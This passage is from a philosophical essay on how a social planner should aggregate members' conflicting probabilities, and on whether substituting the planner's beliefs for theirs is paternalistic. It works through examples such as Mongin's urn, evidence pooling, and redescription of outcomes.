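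A planner who cannot assess the evidence can borrow the estimates of experts, or of an AI system with a good forecasting record. This works best where forecasters make many similar predictions and soon find out whether they were right. But even professionals make systematic mistakes. *Robust Social Planning* (Mudekereza, 2025) cites experiments in which policy professionals tended to hold biased beliefs, and a study of institutional investors who would often have done better by choosing what to sell at random. The planner also has to decide which experts to ask and what to do when they disagree.

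The remaining option is to treat the members' stated beliefs as evidence about the facts. In *Attitude Aggregation for Democratically Structured Groups*, Hart (2017) imagines a steward, a rational agent whose only evidence is the members' honest testimony, and takes the group's belief to be whatever the steward could rationally believe. Suppose three members put the chance of rain tomorrow at 0.6, 0.8 and 0.4. The average is 0.6, but Hart defends a formula that gives 0.8. Multiplying the members' odds of 3:2, 4:1 and 2:3 also gives 0.8, because the first and last cancel out, leaving 4:1. Bayes's rule supports this multiplication if the steward starts at even odds and each member has independent evidence about the weather.

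Hart wants to know what the group itself believes, so it makes sense to use only what the members have said. But a planner deciding about a dam has no reason to ignore the rainfall records. The planner can start from its own evidence and then update on what the members say.

### What the members' reports reveal

Mongin's urn example shows how far such an update can depart from any kind of average. Suppose an urn contains many balls, of which one in ten is white and the rest are black. Two members each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. E is now the event that they drew either no white balls or two. Before the draws, everyone gives E a probability of 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82.

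A member who has drawn a white ball knows that E occurs only if the other member has drawn one too, and so gives E a probability of 0.1. A member who has drawn a black ball gives it 0.9. Each member reports their probability to the planner but not to the other member.

| Balls drawn | Reports | Average | What the planner should conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two white | 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.1 | E is certain |
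| One white, one black | 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.5 | E is impossible |
| Two black | 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.9 | E is certain |

If both members report 0.1, the planner can infer that both drew white balls and that E has occurred, even though it has seen neither ball. Linear and geometric pooling both give E a probability of 0.1. Multiplying the odds does even worse, giving about 0.01, because it treats the two reports as independent evidence against E when together they prove E.

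In the card example, the zeros in Alice's and Bob's probabilities were enough to identify the answer. Here the planner hears only a probability for E. To interpret it, the planner has to know how many balls are white, and that each member saw one ball but not the other member's. It also has to trust the members to reason correctly and report honestly, and they may have reasons to misreport.

Small doubts about these assumptions change the planner's probability a lot. Suppose each member, independently, gives the wrong one of the two reports one time in twenty. Given a report of 0.1, the probability of a white ball is then only about 0.68, and given two such reports, the probability of E is about 0.56. If the members err one time in ten, the planner's probability for E is 0.5.

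The planner also needs to know how the members' information is related. *A Random Dictator Is All You Need* studies a decision-maker who receives yes-or-no recommendations from many similar agents. The decision-maker knows how each agent's recommendation depends on the facts, but not how the recommendations are correlated. When the group is large, the decision-maker best guards against the worst possible correlation by following one randomly chosen agent's recommendation. A planner in that position therefore can't rely on the group's size for protection.

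Mongin uses the urn to argue against a weaker version of the ex ante Pareto principle, in which the planner must follow a unanimous preference only when the members agree on both the probabilities and the utilities behind it. This version excludes plan A and the bridge, and it avoids the impossibility theorem. But if the two members would share a prize, both want to bet against E, and they have the same probabilities and utilities. The planner must then follow them, and is certain to lose the prize.

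The example also shows that an ex post planner can need information about what the members prefer in advance, although some people claim that the ex post criterion does not require it. The planner can infer from the members' preferences about bets on E which balls they drew. An ex post planner does not have to follow those preferences, but it would be foolish to ignore them.

### What changes when the members talk

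The two members now hear each other's reports. Each holds a white ball, hears the other say 0.1, and infers that the other has a white ball too. Both revise their probability for E to 1. If they announce this, nobody learns anything further, and the planner can safely adopt the probability they agree on.

Mongin expects more complicated cases to need more rounds of announcements, and conjectures that no fixed number is enough for every case. He connects this with Robert Aumann's 1976 theorem. According to this theorem, if two people start with the same probabilities, and their current probabilities are common knowledge (each knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on), then their current probabilities must be equal.

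Equal probabilities can still be badly informed. Suppose half the balls in the urn are white. A member then gives E a probability of 0.5 after drawing either colour, so reporting that probability reveals nothing about the colour drawn. The two members could exchange probabilities forever and stay at 0.5, but if they told each other the colours, they would know at once whether E had occurred.

People do not always share the relevant information. In Pivato and Ding (2019), *Deliberation and Epistemic Democracy*, group members disclose private information to persuade others of their current views, which can change as they learn. Whether this improves the group's performance depends on the decision rule, the size of the group and the presence of neutral agents whom the others try to persuade. With the half-white urn, the members agree from the start, so someone who speaks only to persuade has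 no reason to mention the colour. A planner should therefore ask for the members' evidence as well as their conclusions.

### Combining the evidence

*Resolute and Correlated Bayesians* (Babic, Gaba and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining people's evidence instead of their probabilities. Suppose Ahmed has seen a coin land on heads in 30 of 100 tosses, and Beatrice has seen it land on heads in 3 of 10. Both put the chance of heads at 0.3, so any average of their probabilities is also 0.3. But if the next ten tosses all land on heads, the observed frequency rises to 40/110, or about 0.36, for Ahmed and to 13/20, or 0.65, for Beatrice. The group can't work out from the average alone how far to move its own probability. If Ahmed and Beatrice saw different tosses, the group had seen 33 heads in 110 tosses before the last ten, and should now move to 43/120, or about 0.36.

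The group must also avoid counting the same evidence twice. Suppose Netflix asks Ahmed and Beatrice how likely it is that a show by JM will succeed. Ahmed knows of six successes and two failures, while Beatrice knows of two successes and six failures. Both start by treating every success rate as equally likely, in which case Bayes's rule gives

probability of success = (successes + 1) / (shows + 2).

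Ahmed's probability is therefore 0.7 and Beatrice's is 0.3. When they compare lists, they find two failures that appear on both. Between them they know of eight successes and six failures, so the group's probability is 9/16, or about 0.56. It would have been 0.5 with no overlap, and about 0.44 if the two shared cases had been successes.

When the planner cannot see the evidence, perhaps because the forecasts are old or the experts are out of reach, Babic and colleagues work backwards from the members' probabilities to the range that some plausible overlap in evidence could justify. For the original E, the ten wet summers, suppose that each member's probability comes from the same number of similar cases. In member 1's cases, 80% were wet, and in member 2's, 20% were. If the members share all of member 2's wet cases and no dry ones, then 0.8/1.8, or about 44%, of the combined cases were wet.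 If they share all of member 1's dry cases and no wet ones, the figure is 1/1.8, or about 56%. A planner with equal welfare weights accepts plan B only if p(E) is above 0.6, so it can reject plan B without knowing which cases the members share.

Even if both members give E a probability of 0.8, the same reasoning allows the planner's probability to be anywhere from about 0.67 to 0.89. It is at the low end if the members have seen the same wet cases but different dry ones, and at the high end if they have seen the same dry cases but different wet ones.

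Combining the evidence is the most sensible treatment of private information, but it suits some disputes better than others. 

This method works well for coin tosses and shows, where the evidence is a list of similar cases. The people of L who expect T's businessmen to stay away have no such list to share. And people who start from different priors may still disagree after sharing every case.

### Guarding against mistaken models

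A planner may also fear that none of the models it has heard is right. Mudekereza studies a utilitarian planner with this worry, who is no better informed than the members. Each member has a set of probability distributions that they find plausible. The planner forms its own set Q and values a prospect at

V = minₚ { Eₚ[W] + λ · min_q R(p‖q) }, with q in Q.

Here Eₚ[W] is the expected value, under p, of a weighted sum of the members' utilities. The planner searches for the distribution p that makes the prospect look worst, but adds a penalty for p's distance from the nearest distribution in Q. The distance R is the *relative entropy*, Σₛ p(s)·log[p(s)/q(s)]. A smaller λ reduces the penalty and makes the planner more cautious.

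The main theorem makes three further assumptions:

- All the members agree on the ranking of at least one pair of outcomes.
- When two prospects involve only outcomes that the members rank alike, and every member prefers one prospect under all the distributions they find plausible, the planner prefers it too. This limits Q to the members' distributions and averages of them.
- Within that limit, the planner chooses the Q that gives its best available prospect the highest value.

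Mudekereza proves that the planner then adopts a single distribution from one member's set instead of aggregating. Plan B shows why. With equal welfare weights of 1 and λ = 5, the safe plan is worth 12 under any belief, while the value of plan B depends on the belief:

| Planner's p(E) | Value of plan B |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12.5 |
| 0.5 | 10.9 |
| 0.2 | 9.7 |

The average belief of 0.5 gives plan B a value below 11.1, the midpoint of the other two values. An average can therefore never give a plan a higher value than the better of the two beliefs it combines. If the planner kept both beliefs in Q, it would value plan B at 9.7, the lower of the two values. So it adopts member 1's belief of 0.8. Requiring the planner to keep every average in Q changes nothing, since the averages do not affect the value of any prospect.

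The third assumption is the weak point. The planner settles on 0.8 because that makes plan B look better, which is no evidence that the summers will be wet. This is wishful thinking, which is odd for a cautious planner. The test also requires a limited menu of prospects, because all beliefs tie if one of the prospects gives the best possible outcome in every state. A 2026 revision titled *Robust Aggregation of Preferences* presents the result as holding "under several desiderata". It seems more reasonable to give up this way of choosing beliefs than to conclude that a cautious planner must copy one member.

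Aggregation becomes possible again under a different Pareto principle, which applies even to outcomes that the members rank differently. This requires each member to have a preference between two outcomes that leave everyone else indifferent. The planner may then use only distributions that every member with a positive welfare weight finds plausible. If member 1 accepts probabilities for E from 0.4 to 0.9 and member 2 accepts those from 0.1 to 0.6, the planner can use those from 0.4 to 0.6. If the ranges do not overlap, one member determines both the planner's beliefs and its values. Mudekereza recovers a true average when each member's set of plausible distributions is a ball of a regular shape around a central estimate, and all the balls have the same radius, just large enough for them to meet at a single point. With central estimates of 0.8 and 0.2, that point is 0.5. If the balls are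 larger and the planner must use the whole overlap, it still averages the central estimates, but the weights change from one policy to the next.

Kurata and Nakamura, by contrast, require the planner to keep every distribution that all the members find plausible, because they think the true distribution is more likely to be among these.

### When planners disagree

The hardest objection to using the planner's probabilities is that they are one more opinion. If the planner is a committee, its members may disagree about the probabilities, and they then face the problem that the planner was supposed to solve.

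Suppose planner 1 has p(E) = 0.8 and puts a weight of three quarters on member 1's welfare and one quarter on member 2's. Planner 2 has p(E) = 0.2 and the opposite weights. Each values plan A at 6.5 and the safe plan at 6, so the committee unanimously prefers plan A, though the planners' reasons conflict, as the members' did. A chair who weighs both members equally would reject plan A whatever the probability of E, and so would have to overrule the whole committee. If there were two chairs, they could also disagree with each other.

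As with the members, the problem arises only if the planners differ in both their probabilities and their values. So a source of probabilities can stop the regress if it gives planners with different values the same probabilities.

The planner's personal judgement cannot justify using its probabilities instead of the members'. A government can give one planner the final say, but that settles only who decides, and a member who is overruled can still ask why the planner's guess should count for more than their own. Mudekereza's selection rule makes the choice even harder to justify, because the probabilities it selects can depend on the planner's values. If the two planners on the committee apply it to the safe plan and plans A and B, with little fear that their models are mistaken, planner 1 adopts a probability of 0.8 and planner 2 adopts 0.2, purely because their values differ.

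If planners rely on expert estimates, the dispute becomes one about which experts to use. Planners can settle it by comparing track records, but only on subjects where forecasters have made enough predictions to compare. Planners who update on the members' reports will also reach the same probabilities if they share a prior and agree on how the members formed their beliefs. In the urn example, every planner who knows the set-up reaches the same conclusion. In most public decisions, the planners would first have to agree on what each member has seen and how well each member reasons.

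Appealing to the evidence gives the best answer, because planners who disagree can then ask which of them has misread it. But it requires the strong assumption that the same evidence supports only one probability. Hart allows that it may support more than one. If the steward could rationally hold any probability from 0.4 to 0.8 for rain tomorrow, Hart treats the group as neutral among all the probabilities in that range. A planner with such a range may be unable to rank some prospects, or may need a further rule for choosing a probability within it.

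One could also accept the disagreement and add a second stage. Segal and Zhou, in *Aggregating Wrong Preferences*, consider people who do not want to count preferences they regard as wrong. In the first of their two methods, each person starts by correcting everyone's preferences and aggregating them. If people also correct beliefs, they can end up with different probabilities as well as different values, and Mongin's theorem then applies to whoever has to combine the results.

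Planners do not always need to agree on a probability. If they weigh the members equally and the evidence supports any value of p(E) from 0.4 to 0.55, they can disagree about the value and still all reject plan B. Their disagreement affects the decision only if their probabilities fall on both sides of 0.6.

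## Is it paternalistic to replace people's beliefs?

A planner can have excellent grounds for its probabilities without having the right to substitute them for the members' own. The usual objection is that doing so is paternalistic.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, an act is paternalistic if it interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, without their consent and only for their own good. In the entry's terms, a *weak* paternalist interferes only with people's mistakes about facts, while a *strong* one also interferes with their mistakes about values. Both would stop a man from jumping out of a window because he believes he will float to the ground, but only the strong paternalist would stop him if he jumps because he thinks it important to be spontaneous. The ex post planner keeps the members' utilities and changes only the probabilities, so it is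 at most a weak paternalist.

### Two uses of one term

Philosophers mostly use "epistemic paternalism" for something other than replacing people's beliefs. Alvin Goldman started the discussion in 1991 with cases such as a judge keeping misleading evidence from a jury. He questioned the norm that whoever controls the evidence on a question should pass on everything relevant that they can easily share (quoted in full in *Science communication, paternalism, and spillovers*, 2025). Croce explains in *Epistemic Paternalism and Epistemic Authority* that, on Goldman's view, a more reliable party protects a less reliable one by limiting the latter's freedom to use its own judgement.

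Later writers have widened the term. Jackson (2021), in *What's Epistemic about Epistemic Paternalism?*, points out that giving people information they did not want, or choosing the order in which they hear it, can also interfere with their thinking. Jackson tentatively defines epistemic paternalism as significant and intentional interference with someone's inquiry, without their consent, for their own epistemic good, such as truer or better justified beliefs. People rarely interfere for this reason alone. A judge who shields a jury from bad evidence, for example, mainly wants the innocent to go free. *Epistemic Paternalism Reconsidered* (2020) includes a debate over whether the phenomenon differs from ordinary paternalism at all.

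In the debate about collective choice, epistemic paternalism means setting aside people's own beliefs, for their good, when judging what is best for them. Goldman's judge does nearly the reverse, influencing what the jurors believe but leaving the verdict to them. The ex post planner can leave the members' beliefs alone, and even publish all its evidence, but those beliefs do not determine its judgment of what is best.

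### The charge

The charge of paternalism is hardest to answer when the members agree with each other. Plan F is the earlier plan that gives each member 10 if E, the ten wet summers, occurs and nothing otherwise. Both members give E a probability of 0.8, so they prefer plan F to the safe plan. This time the planner has studied the same rainfall records as the members but gives E a probability of 0.5, which is still low enough for a planner with equal weights to reject plan F.

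The members can object on several grounds. They will bear the whole risk, and people are entitled to take risks based on their own judgment. They formed their beliefs themselves and accept responsibility for them. The records do not prove that 0.8 is wrong, and careful people can interpret the same records differently. The planner has also counted its own opinion and ignored theirs, although there are two of them and it knows nothing they don't.

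This last complaint is as much about people's standing to make their own decisions as about their welfare. On Kantian views, taking a decision away from a competent adult treats that person merely as a means to their own good, however mistaken the decision was. One might answer that a belief supported by the evidence cannot wrong anybody, so a planner does the members no injustice by thinking them overconfident. But one could also hold that regarding people as equals requires more evidence before concluding that they have misjudged their own affairs. A planner that prefers its own 0.5 to the members' 0.8 based on records that everyone has read would probably not meet that higher standard.

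### Where the charge applies

The charge of paternalism does not apply equally to every unanimous preference that the planner rejects. The comparison below uses equal weights and the members' beliefs as given for each plan.

| Plan | If E | If not E | Members' p(E) | Planner rejects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 0) | (0, 10) | 0.8 and 0.2 | whatever its p(E) |
| B | (14, 0) | (0, 9) | 0.8 and 0.2 | if its p(E) is below 0.6 |
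| F | (10, 10) | (0, 0) | 0.8 and 0.8 | if its p(E) is below 0.6 |

A planner can reject plan A without any opinion about the weather. In *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012) defend this kind of rejection with a version of statewise dominance that they call the Principle of Full Information: if you would rightly rank two options the same way in every state, you should rank them that way now. In their main example, two ten-year-old boys, Adam and Bill, will soon go blind unless a stranger gives them both the same one of two medicines. The first leaves each boy with a considerable impairment, at a utility of 0.8. The second leaves one boy with perfect sight, at 1, and the other with a severe impairment, at 0.65, and each boy is equally likely to be the one who does worse. The second medicine therefore gives each boy a higher expected utility, 0.825. But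 a stranger who gives enough weight to the worse off would choose the first medicine if she knew which boy would do worse under the second, whichever boy it was. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve conclude that she should also choose the first medicine when she doesn't know.

They imagine that each boy has a guardian who considers only that boy's interests. If the guardians know no more than the stranger, both favour the second medicine. If the guardians knew the outcome, they would disagree, and the stranger would side with the guardian of the boy who was about to lose. Since she cares about the boys' real interests, she should listen to the informed guardians, and she can predict what she would decide after hearing them.

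The same reasoning applies to plan A, except that the decision depends on totals rather than equality. Informed advisers would disagree, with one reporting a gain of 4 and the other a loss of 6. Because the loss is larger, a planner who weights both people equally would side with the person who loses, whatever the weather, and so does not replace anyone's belief with its own.

The planner has still overruled both members for the good of only one, since the member who is right about the weather would have done better under plan A. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls this pattern *impure* paternalism. Its example is a ban on making cigarettes, which restrains manufacturers to protect smokers who accept the risk. Plan A is an odd case because the planner doesn't know which member it is protecting.

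The principle gives no guidance on plans B and F. An informed planner would choose either of them over the safe plan if E occurs, and the safe plan otherwise, so a planner that does not know the weather has to rely on a probability. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve accept this limit, saying that their argument has no force where only one person's interests are at stake or where everyone gains or loses together, as they do under plan F.

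### What people would want if they knew

One reply to the charge is that people hold beliefs in order to get what they want, so correcting a belief can help the person who holds it. John Harsanyi, whose theorem made the Pareto principle look so powerful, took this view himself. His *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* defends what he calls preference utilitarianism, which defines social utility in terms of people's own preferences. Harsanyi argues that social utility should count people's *true* preferences rather than their *manifest* ones. Manifest preferences are those that show in behaviour, including any that rest on false beliefs or careless reasoning. True preferences are those a person would have with all the relevant facts, careful reasoning and a calm state of mind. His *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (1992) similarly distinguishes "actual" from "informed"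 preferences.

If someone wants to drink from a well because they don't know it is poisoned, their manifest preference is to drink and their true preference is not to. Stopping them serves the aim that made them want the water. Harsanyi's distinction would also remove the conflict between unanimity and coherence, since people who know all the facts cannot disagree about the probability of E.

But nobody has all the facts about the next ten summers. Fully informed members would want plan F if E will occur and the safe plan if not. The planner can't tell which of these is their true preference without knowing whether E will occur, and it only assigns E a probability of 0.5. The members could just as well use their own probability of 0.8 to conclude that they would probably want plan F. So Harsanyi's distinction supports a planner who knows that the well is poisoned, but it doesn't favour one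 guess about the weather over another. One could lower the standard and ask what the members would prefer if they responded correctly to the evidence now available. This helps only if that evidence supports a single probability, which the members deny.

A planner that starts correcting preferences may also find it hard to stop. *Utility, informed preference, or happiness* argues that Harsanyi's reasons for moving from actual to informed preferences also imply that only happiness ultimately matters. It regards some preferences as irrational, including those that give too little weight to future welfare. A planner that corrected these would change the members' utilities as well as their probabilities, and so would be a strong paternalist. The ex post criterion corrects only beliefs about facts, and its defenders need a reason for stopping there. Their best reason is that beliefs can be wrong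 in a way that tastes cannot.

### What is good for people and what they prefer

Another reply is that unanimity was always about welfare, not preferences. Mongin complains that welfare economists have long confused the Pareto principle with the principle of compatible welfare, which is that the planner should choose what makes everybody better off. He quotes the economist J. de V. Graaff, who defined a person's "welfare map" as identical with their "preference map", and says economists still draw conclusions about welfare from premises about preference. If everyone would like a new market to open, for instance, it doesn't follow that the market will make everyone better off.

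John Broome builds his theory in *Weighing Goods* (1991) on the *principle of personal good*. According to this principle, if two prospects are equally good for each person, they are equally good overall, and if one is at least as good for everyone and better for someone, it is better overall. Broome rejects the corresponding principle for preferences, because someone who misjudges the odds can prefer the prospect that is worse for them.

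To apply a principle of this kind under uncertainty, the planner needs to know how good a prospect is for each member before the state is known. The ex post planner can work this out with its own probabilities p:

Gᵢ = Σₛ p(s)·uᵢ(s)

Here Gᵢ is member i's expected welfare as the planner estimates it. If the welfare function is a weighted sum, the planner can add up over states first or over members first, and the total is the same:

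W = r₁G₁ + r₂G₂ + … + rₙGₙ

If the weights are positive, a prospect that raises every Gᵢ also raises W. The planner therefore still satisfies a Pareto principle, which requires it to prefer whatever it expects to be better for every member.

This restated principle never supports plan A over the safe plan because, as with the duel, no single probability makes plan A better for both members. It doesn't support plan B either, since plan B benefits member 1 only if p(E) is above about 0.43 and member 2 only if p(E) is below about 0.33.

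Under the restated principle, the planner respects people's aims, because it uses their own utilities and can't choose an option that it expects to be worse for every one of them. But the principle doesn't take into account what anyone chooses or prefers under uncertainty. The planner's estimate for plan F is 5 for each member, against 6 for the safe plan, so the principle *requires* it to reject the plan that both members want. The unanimity here is only among estimates that the planner has calculated itself. Broome's principle is a plausible account of what makes a prospect good for people, but it doesn't answer someone who claims a right to decide.

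A planner that cares about equality may break even the restated principle. Suppose for a moment that everyone gives E a probability of 0.5, and that the alternative to plan F is 4.9 for each member. This is the choice in which the square-root planner turned down a shared gamble although no inequality was at stake. Fleurbaey's *Assessing risky social situations* proposes a remedy. Before averaging over the states, the planner replaces each outcome with its *equally distributed equivalent*, the level of utility that would be just as good if everyone had it. For two members and square roots, this is

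e = [(√u₁ + √u₂) / 2]²

Plan F now scores 10 or 0, with an average of 5, so the planner accepts it, as the members do. Plan A scores only 2.5 in either state, so the planner still rejects it for its inequality. Fleurbaey proves that only criteria of this general form satisfy three conditions: the planner never prefers an option whose outcome it finds worse in every state, it follows everyone's interests when there is no risk, and it follows everyone's expected interests when they all share the same fate. The expected interests in the last condition are calculated with the planner's probabilities, so the remedy removes the paternalism that came from misplaced caution but not the kind that comes from overriding people's beliefs.

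### Responsibility for one's beliefs

Neither reply addresses the members' claim that they are ready to answer for their beliefs. In *Mill versus paternalism*, Arneson (1980) distinguishes freedom, the opportunity to act on one's desires, from autonomy, the right to make voluntary choices about one's own affairs and take responsibility for the consequences. A paternalist may increase someone's freedom by keeping more options open for later, but in Arneson's view the paternalist always reduces their autonomy, however well things turn out.

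Members can also be held partly responsible for their beliefs. In *Social decision under uncertainty and responsibility for beliefs*, Hayashi and Lombardi (2016) let the planner assign each member a set of probabilities and value a prospect for that member at the lowest expected utility that any probability in the set gives. If the set contains only the member's own belief, the member is fully responsible for it. With a wider set, the planner takes over some of the responsibility and is more cautious on the member's behalf. Suppose the planner assigns member 1 every probability for E from 0.5 to 0.8. The planner then values plan B for member 1 at 14 × 0.5 = 7, instead of the 11.2 that member 1 expects.

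Within this approach, the ordinary ex ante Pareto principle rules out such caution because it requires the planner to use only each member's own belief. Hayashi and Lombardi study a weaker condition, *Collective ex ante Pareto*, which binds the planner when every member does at least as well according to every belief that any of them holds. Plans A and B do not meet this condition because member 2 would do badly by member 1's probabilities. Plan C, which gives (9, 7) if E occurs and (7, 9) if not, meets it because neither member's expectation falls below 7.4 on either belief. Plan F also meets it when both members assign E a probability of 0.8.

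Under the weaker condition, the planner may assign a member only probabilities within the range of the members' beliefs. The published version, *Fair social decision under uncertainty and belief disagreements* (2018), no longer lists individual responsibility among its aims, but it keeps this limit and describes any further departure from the ex ante principle as "excess" paternalism. On this view, a planner may use member 1's doubts to protect member 2, but not use doubts that neither member has to protect them both.

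Qu (2017), in *Belief-Consistent-Pareto Dominance*, reaches a similar position about shared beliefs. Where people's beliefs coincide, Qu thinks a society without better information should accept them, because no one can prove beforehand that a subjective probability is wrong and the usual case for intervening is that beliefs conflict. In his example, Alice and Bob bet on what fills a pillow. They agree that it has a 10% chance of containing goose down, in which case both gain, but each expects to win the bet if it contains one of the two cheaper fillings. A planner who assumed a much higher chance of goose down could find a single belief under which the bet benefits both. Qu does not allow this, because it would override the only probability on which Alice and Bob agree.

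The exception for better information matters because the two people who bet against the joker also agreed. But it doesn't apply to the planner in the case of plan F, because that planner has seen only what the members have seen.

Responsibility is a weaker argument where the members disagree. If member 2 wanted plan A and the summers turn out wet, member 2 has no complaint and nobody owes compensation, so member 2 should bear the loss. But the losing member's responsibility is not enough reason for the planner to have preferred a plan that was sure to leave one member with nothing.

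### Ranking a plan and forbidding it

A planner can rank plan F below the safe plan, publish its ranking and still let the members go ahead with F. This would not meet the first part of the Stanford Encyclopedia's definition of paternalism, which is interference with liberty or autonomy. The planner could also go further than advice without prohibiting F, by making the safe plan the default. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein recommend "nudges" of this kind, such as enrolling employees in a pension scheme by default while leaving them free to opt out.

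The reply is sound, though limited. The ex post criterion ranks options by how good they are, and we need a further premise to conclude that we may stop people from choosing an option that is worse for them. Mongin's distinction between voting for something and preferring it is also relevant, because a unanimous vote can have authority simply as the citizens' own decision. He thinks spurious unanimity is a problem for democratic sovereignty, but not one serious enough to call that sovereignty into question. So if the members have the authority to choose plan A and vote for it, a planner may be bound to carry it out even if the planner correctly believes it is the worse plan.

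But planners usually rank options in order to act, and often nothing will happen unless they act. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve consider such a case, in which Adam and Bill are adults who both ask for the risky medicine. They doubt that the stranger would violate anyone's autonomy by refusing, because the medicines are hers and autonomy requires deference only on choices that a person has a right to make. They also doubt that deferring to a poorly informed preference does much to promote a person's autonomy. The first point is convincing for a charity that spends its own money. It is less convincing for a government that refuses to build a dam with taxes paid by the people who want it, and least convincing for a trustee.

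Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve make a partial exception for agents. If Adam and Bill had each hired the same person to pursue his expected interests, that person might well have good reason to do what both want. The paper's real example is breast cancer screening. In 2009, a US task force advised against routine mammograms for women in their forties because it judged that the expected harms to each woman slightly outweighed the expected benefits. A doctor acting as a woman's agent should not recommend something she can expect to make her worse off. But Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve argue that public officials are also responsible for how health is distributed, so a small expected gain to each woman from skipping routine screening does not settle what officials should do. How far a planner may depart from what people want therefore depends on the planner's role, which is not part of any formula for W.

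### Shared projects and private gambles

Most people would object more strongly to a planner that forbids a private gamble than to one that turns down a public project. Suppose member 1 can keep a sure 6 or plant a crop that will be worth 10 in a wet decade and nothing in a dry one. Nobody else gains or loses. If the planner's p(E) is 0.5, it values the crop at 5 and ranks it below the sure 6. The ex post criterion makes no exception for risks that fall only on the person who chooses them, so anyone who wants such an exception has to add it as a right.

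The two kinds of case can be hard to tell apart. Suppose member 2 has a similar choice, with a crop that is worth 10 in a dry decade and nothing in a wet one. If both members plant, the outcome is (10, 0) if E and (0, 10) if not, which is exactly plan A. If we describe plan A as a joint project, it needs the planner's approval, and the planner has a good reason to refuse. If we describe it as two farmers planting their own fields, it looks like none of the planner's business, although one of them is still bound to lose everything. The utilities are the same in both descriptions, but the right to decide belongs to different people. The planner can easily reject plan A without a view about E, but that doesn't establish that the planner has the right to decide.

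A planner that favours equality cannot simply agree to follow each person's expected interests in private gambles, even if everyone accepts the same odds. Fleurbaey's paper shows why. Take a fair coin and three options:

| Option | Heads | Tails | Expected for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both safe | (2, 2) | (2, 2) | 2 and 2 |
| Member 1 gambles alone | (4.01, 2) | (0.01, 2) | 2.01 and 2 |
| Both share a gamble | (2.99, 2.99) | (0.99, 0.99) | 1.99 and 1.99 |

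A planner that respects private gambles and also respects risks that everyone shares equally ranks the lone gamble above safety and safety above the shared gamble, so it must rank the lone gamble above the shared one. But a planner that adds up square roots scores the lone gamble at 3.42 on heads and 1.51 on tails, and the shared gamble at 3.46 and 1.99, so it ranks the shared gamble higher however the coin lands. Fleurbaey proves that a planner that keeps statewise dominance and always respects such gambles must rank prospects by a weighted sum of expected utilities, which rules out a preference for equality.

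Some philosophers doubt that private gambles deserve so much protection. *How wrong is Paternalism?* argues against the common view that paternalism is wrong, all things considered, whenever it interferes with autonomy. That view assumes a moral difference between interfering with choices that affect only the chooser and interfering with those that affect others. The paper contends that reasons of well-being cannot ground this difference and that reasons of autonomy cannot adequately explain it. Even if that is right, the distinction can still matter here. In a private gamble, the person who holds the belief also bears the consequences. In a shared project, member 1's confidence in rain helps bring about a plan that could leave member 2 with nothing, and member 2 consents to it on the basis of a forecast that member 1 thinks is wrong.

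### Telling people first

A planner can tell people what it knows before overruling them. John Stuart Mill gives the example of a man about to cross a damaged bridge. If there is no time or no common language to warn him, a passer-by may hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the danger. The philosopher Joel Feinberg called this position *soft paternalism*. It allows others to step in to inform someone or point out a flaw in their reasoning, but requires them to respect any voluntary choice the person then makes.

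This works well where the planner has information the members lack. Suppose the members give E a probability of 0.8 because they have seen only the last twenty years of records. If the full century of records leads them to lower it to 0.55, they will value plan F at 5.5 and give it up themselves. The planner gets the result it wanted without overruling anyone, and if the planner has missed something, the members can say so.

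Informing people can itself be paternalistic, though. Jackson discusses patients who would rather not know about their medical condition. A doctor who tells them anyway, to improve their beliefs, is interfering with them in the sense philosophers mean by paternalism. A planner that wants a particular answer will also be tempted to stress the dry years and mention the wet ones last. It would then be acting much like Goldman's judge, with less excuse, because the judge has no stake in the verdict. The planner should release all the records, including those that support the members' view. Some people, however, cannot weigh the information at all. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve made Adam and Bill children to set aside the claim that their autonomy calls for deference.

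Suppose that everyone has now seen all the evidence, and the members still give E a probability of 0.8 while the planner still gives it 0.5. The planner then has little reason to refuse plan F. It has no evidence that the members lack, the members know its opinion, and they would bear any loss. If it still refuses, it does so only because it disagrees with them, and the charge of paternalism seems right.

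Plan B is a harder case. Suppose that after discussion member 1's probability is still 0.8, member 2's is still 0.2, and the planner's is 0.5. By the planner's estimate, the plan is worth 7 to member 1 and 4.5 to member 2, so member 1 gains 1 and member 2 loses 1.5. On Feinberg's view, the planner should allow the plan, since member 2 has heard the warning and accepts the risk. A planner who refuses can reply that member 1 also thinks the plan is bad for member 2, and would value it at only 1.8 for member 2. Refusing is therefore less presumptuous than with plan F, because member 1 shares the planner's doubt about member 2's forecast. Whether that is enough to justify refusing depends on whose land and money the plan uses, and on whether it also binds people who never had the chance to hear the evidence or to object.

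## Can redescribing the outcomes reverse the verdict?

The ex post planner's best answer to the charge of paternalism is that it corrects only people's beliefs and leaves their values alone. But the number a member attaches to an outcome may already reflect beliefs. Member 1 might value a good harvest at 10 partly because of the price they expect it to fetch. *Flipping and ex post aggregation* (Hild, Jeffrey and Risse, 2003) develops this into an objection by showing that an ex post planner's ranking can reverse when the planner describes the same options in more detail, even though every member's ranking stays the same.

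### Three descriptions of plan A

Suppose a planner weights the members equally and first treats each plan as a single outcome. Plan A is then worth 8 to each member and the safe plan 6, so plan A has the higher total, 16 to 12. At this level of description nothing is uncertain, and even the ex post Pareto principle requires the planner to choose plan A.

If the planner splits plan A by the weather, its outcomes are (10, 0) if E and (0, 10) if not. The total is now 10 in either state, and the safe plan ranks higher.

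Now suppose the 10 is itself an average. Whoever's land suits the weather will have a large harvest, which is worth 20 if a new export market opens and nothing if it doesn't. Each member thinks the market has an even chance of opening for their own crop, and so values the harvest at 10, as before. The planner puts the chance at 70%. Whatever p(E) is, the planner now values plan A at 0.7 × 20 = 14, so it prefers plan A again.

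| Description of plan A | Worth to each member | Planner's total | Total for the safe plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| One outcome | 8 | 16 | 12 |
| Split by the weather | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| Split by the weather and the market | 8 | 14 | 12 |

A fourth description could reverse the ranking again. If the 20 turns out to be a gamble that the recipient thinks is equally likely to yield 40 or nothing, but the planner thinks the 40 is only 30% likely, plan A's value drops to 0.7 × 0.3 × 40 = 8.4.

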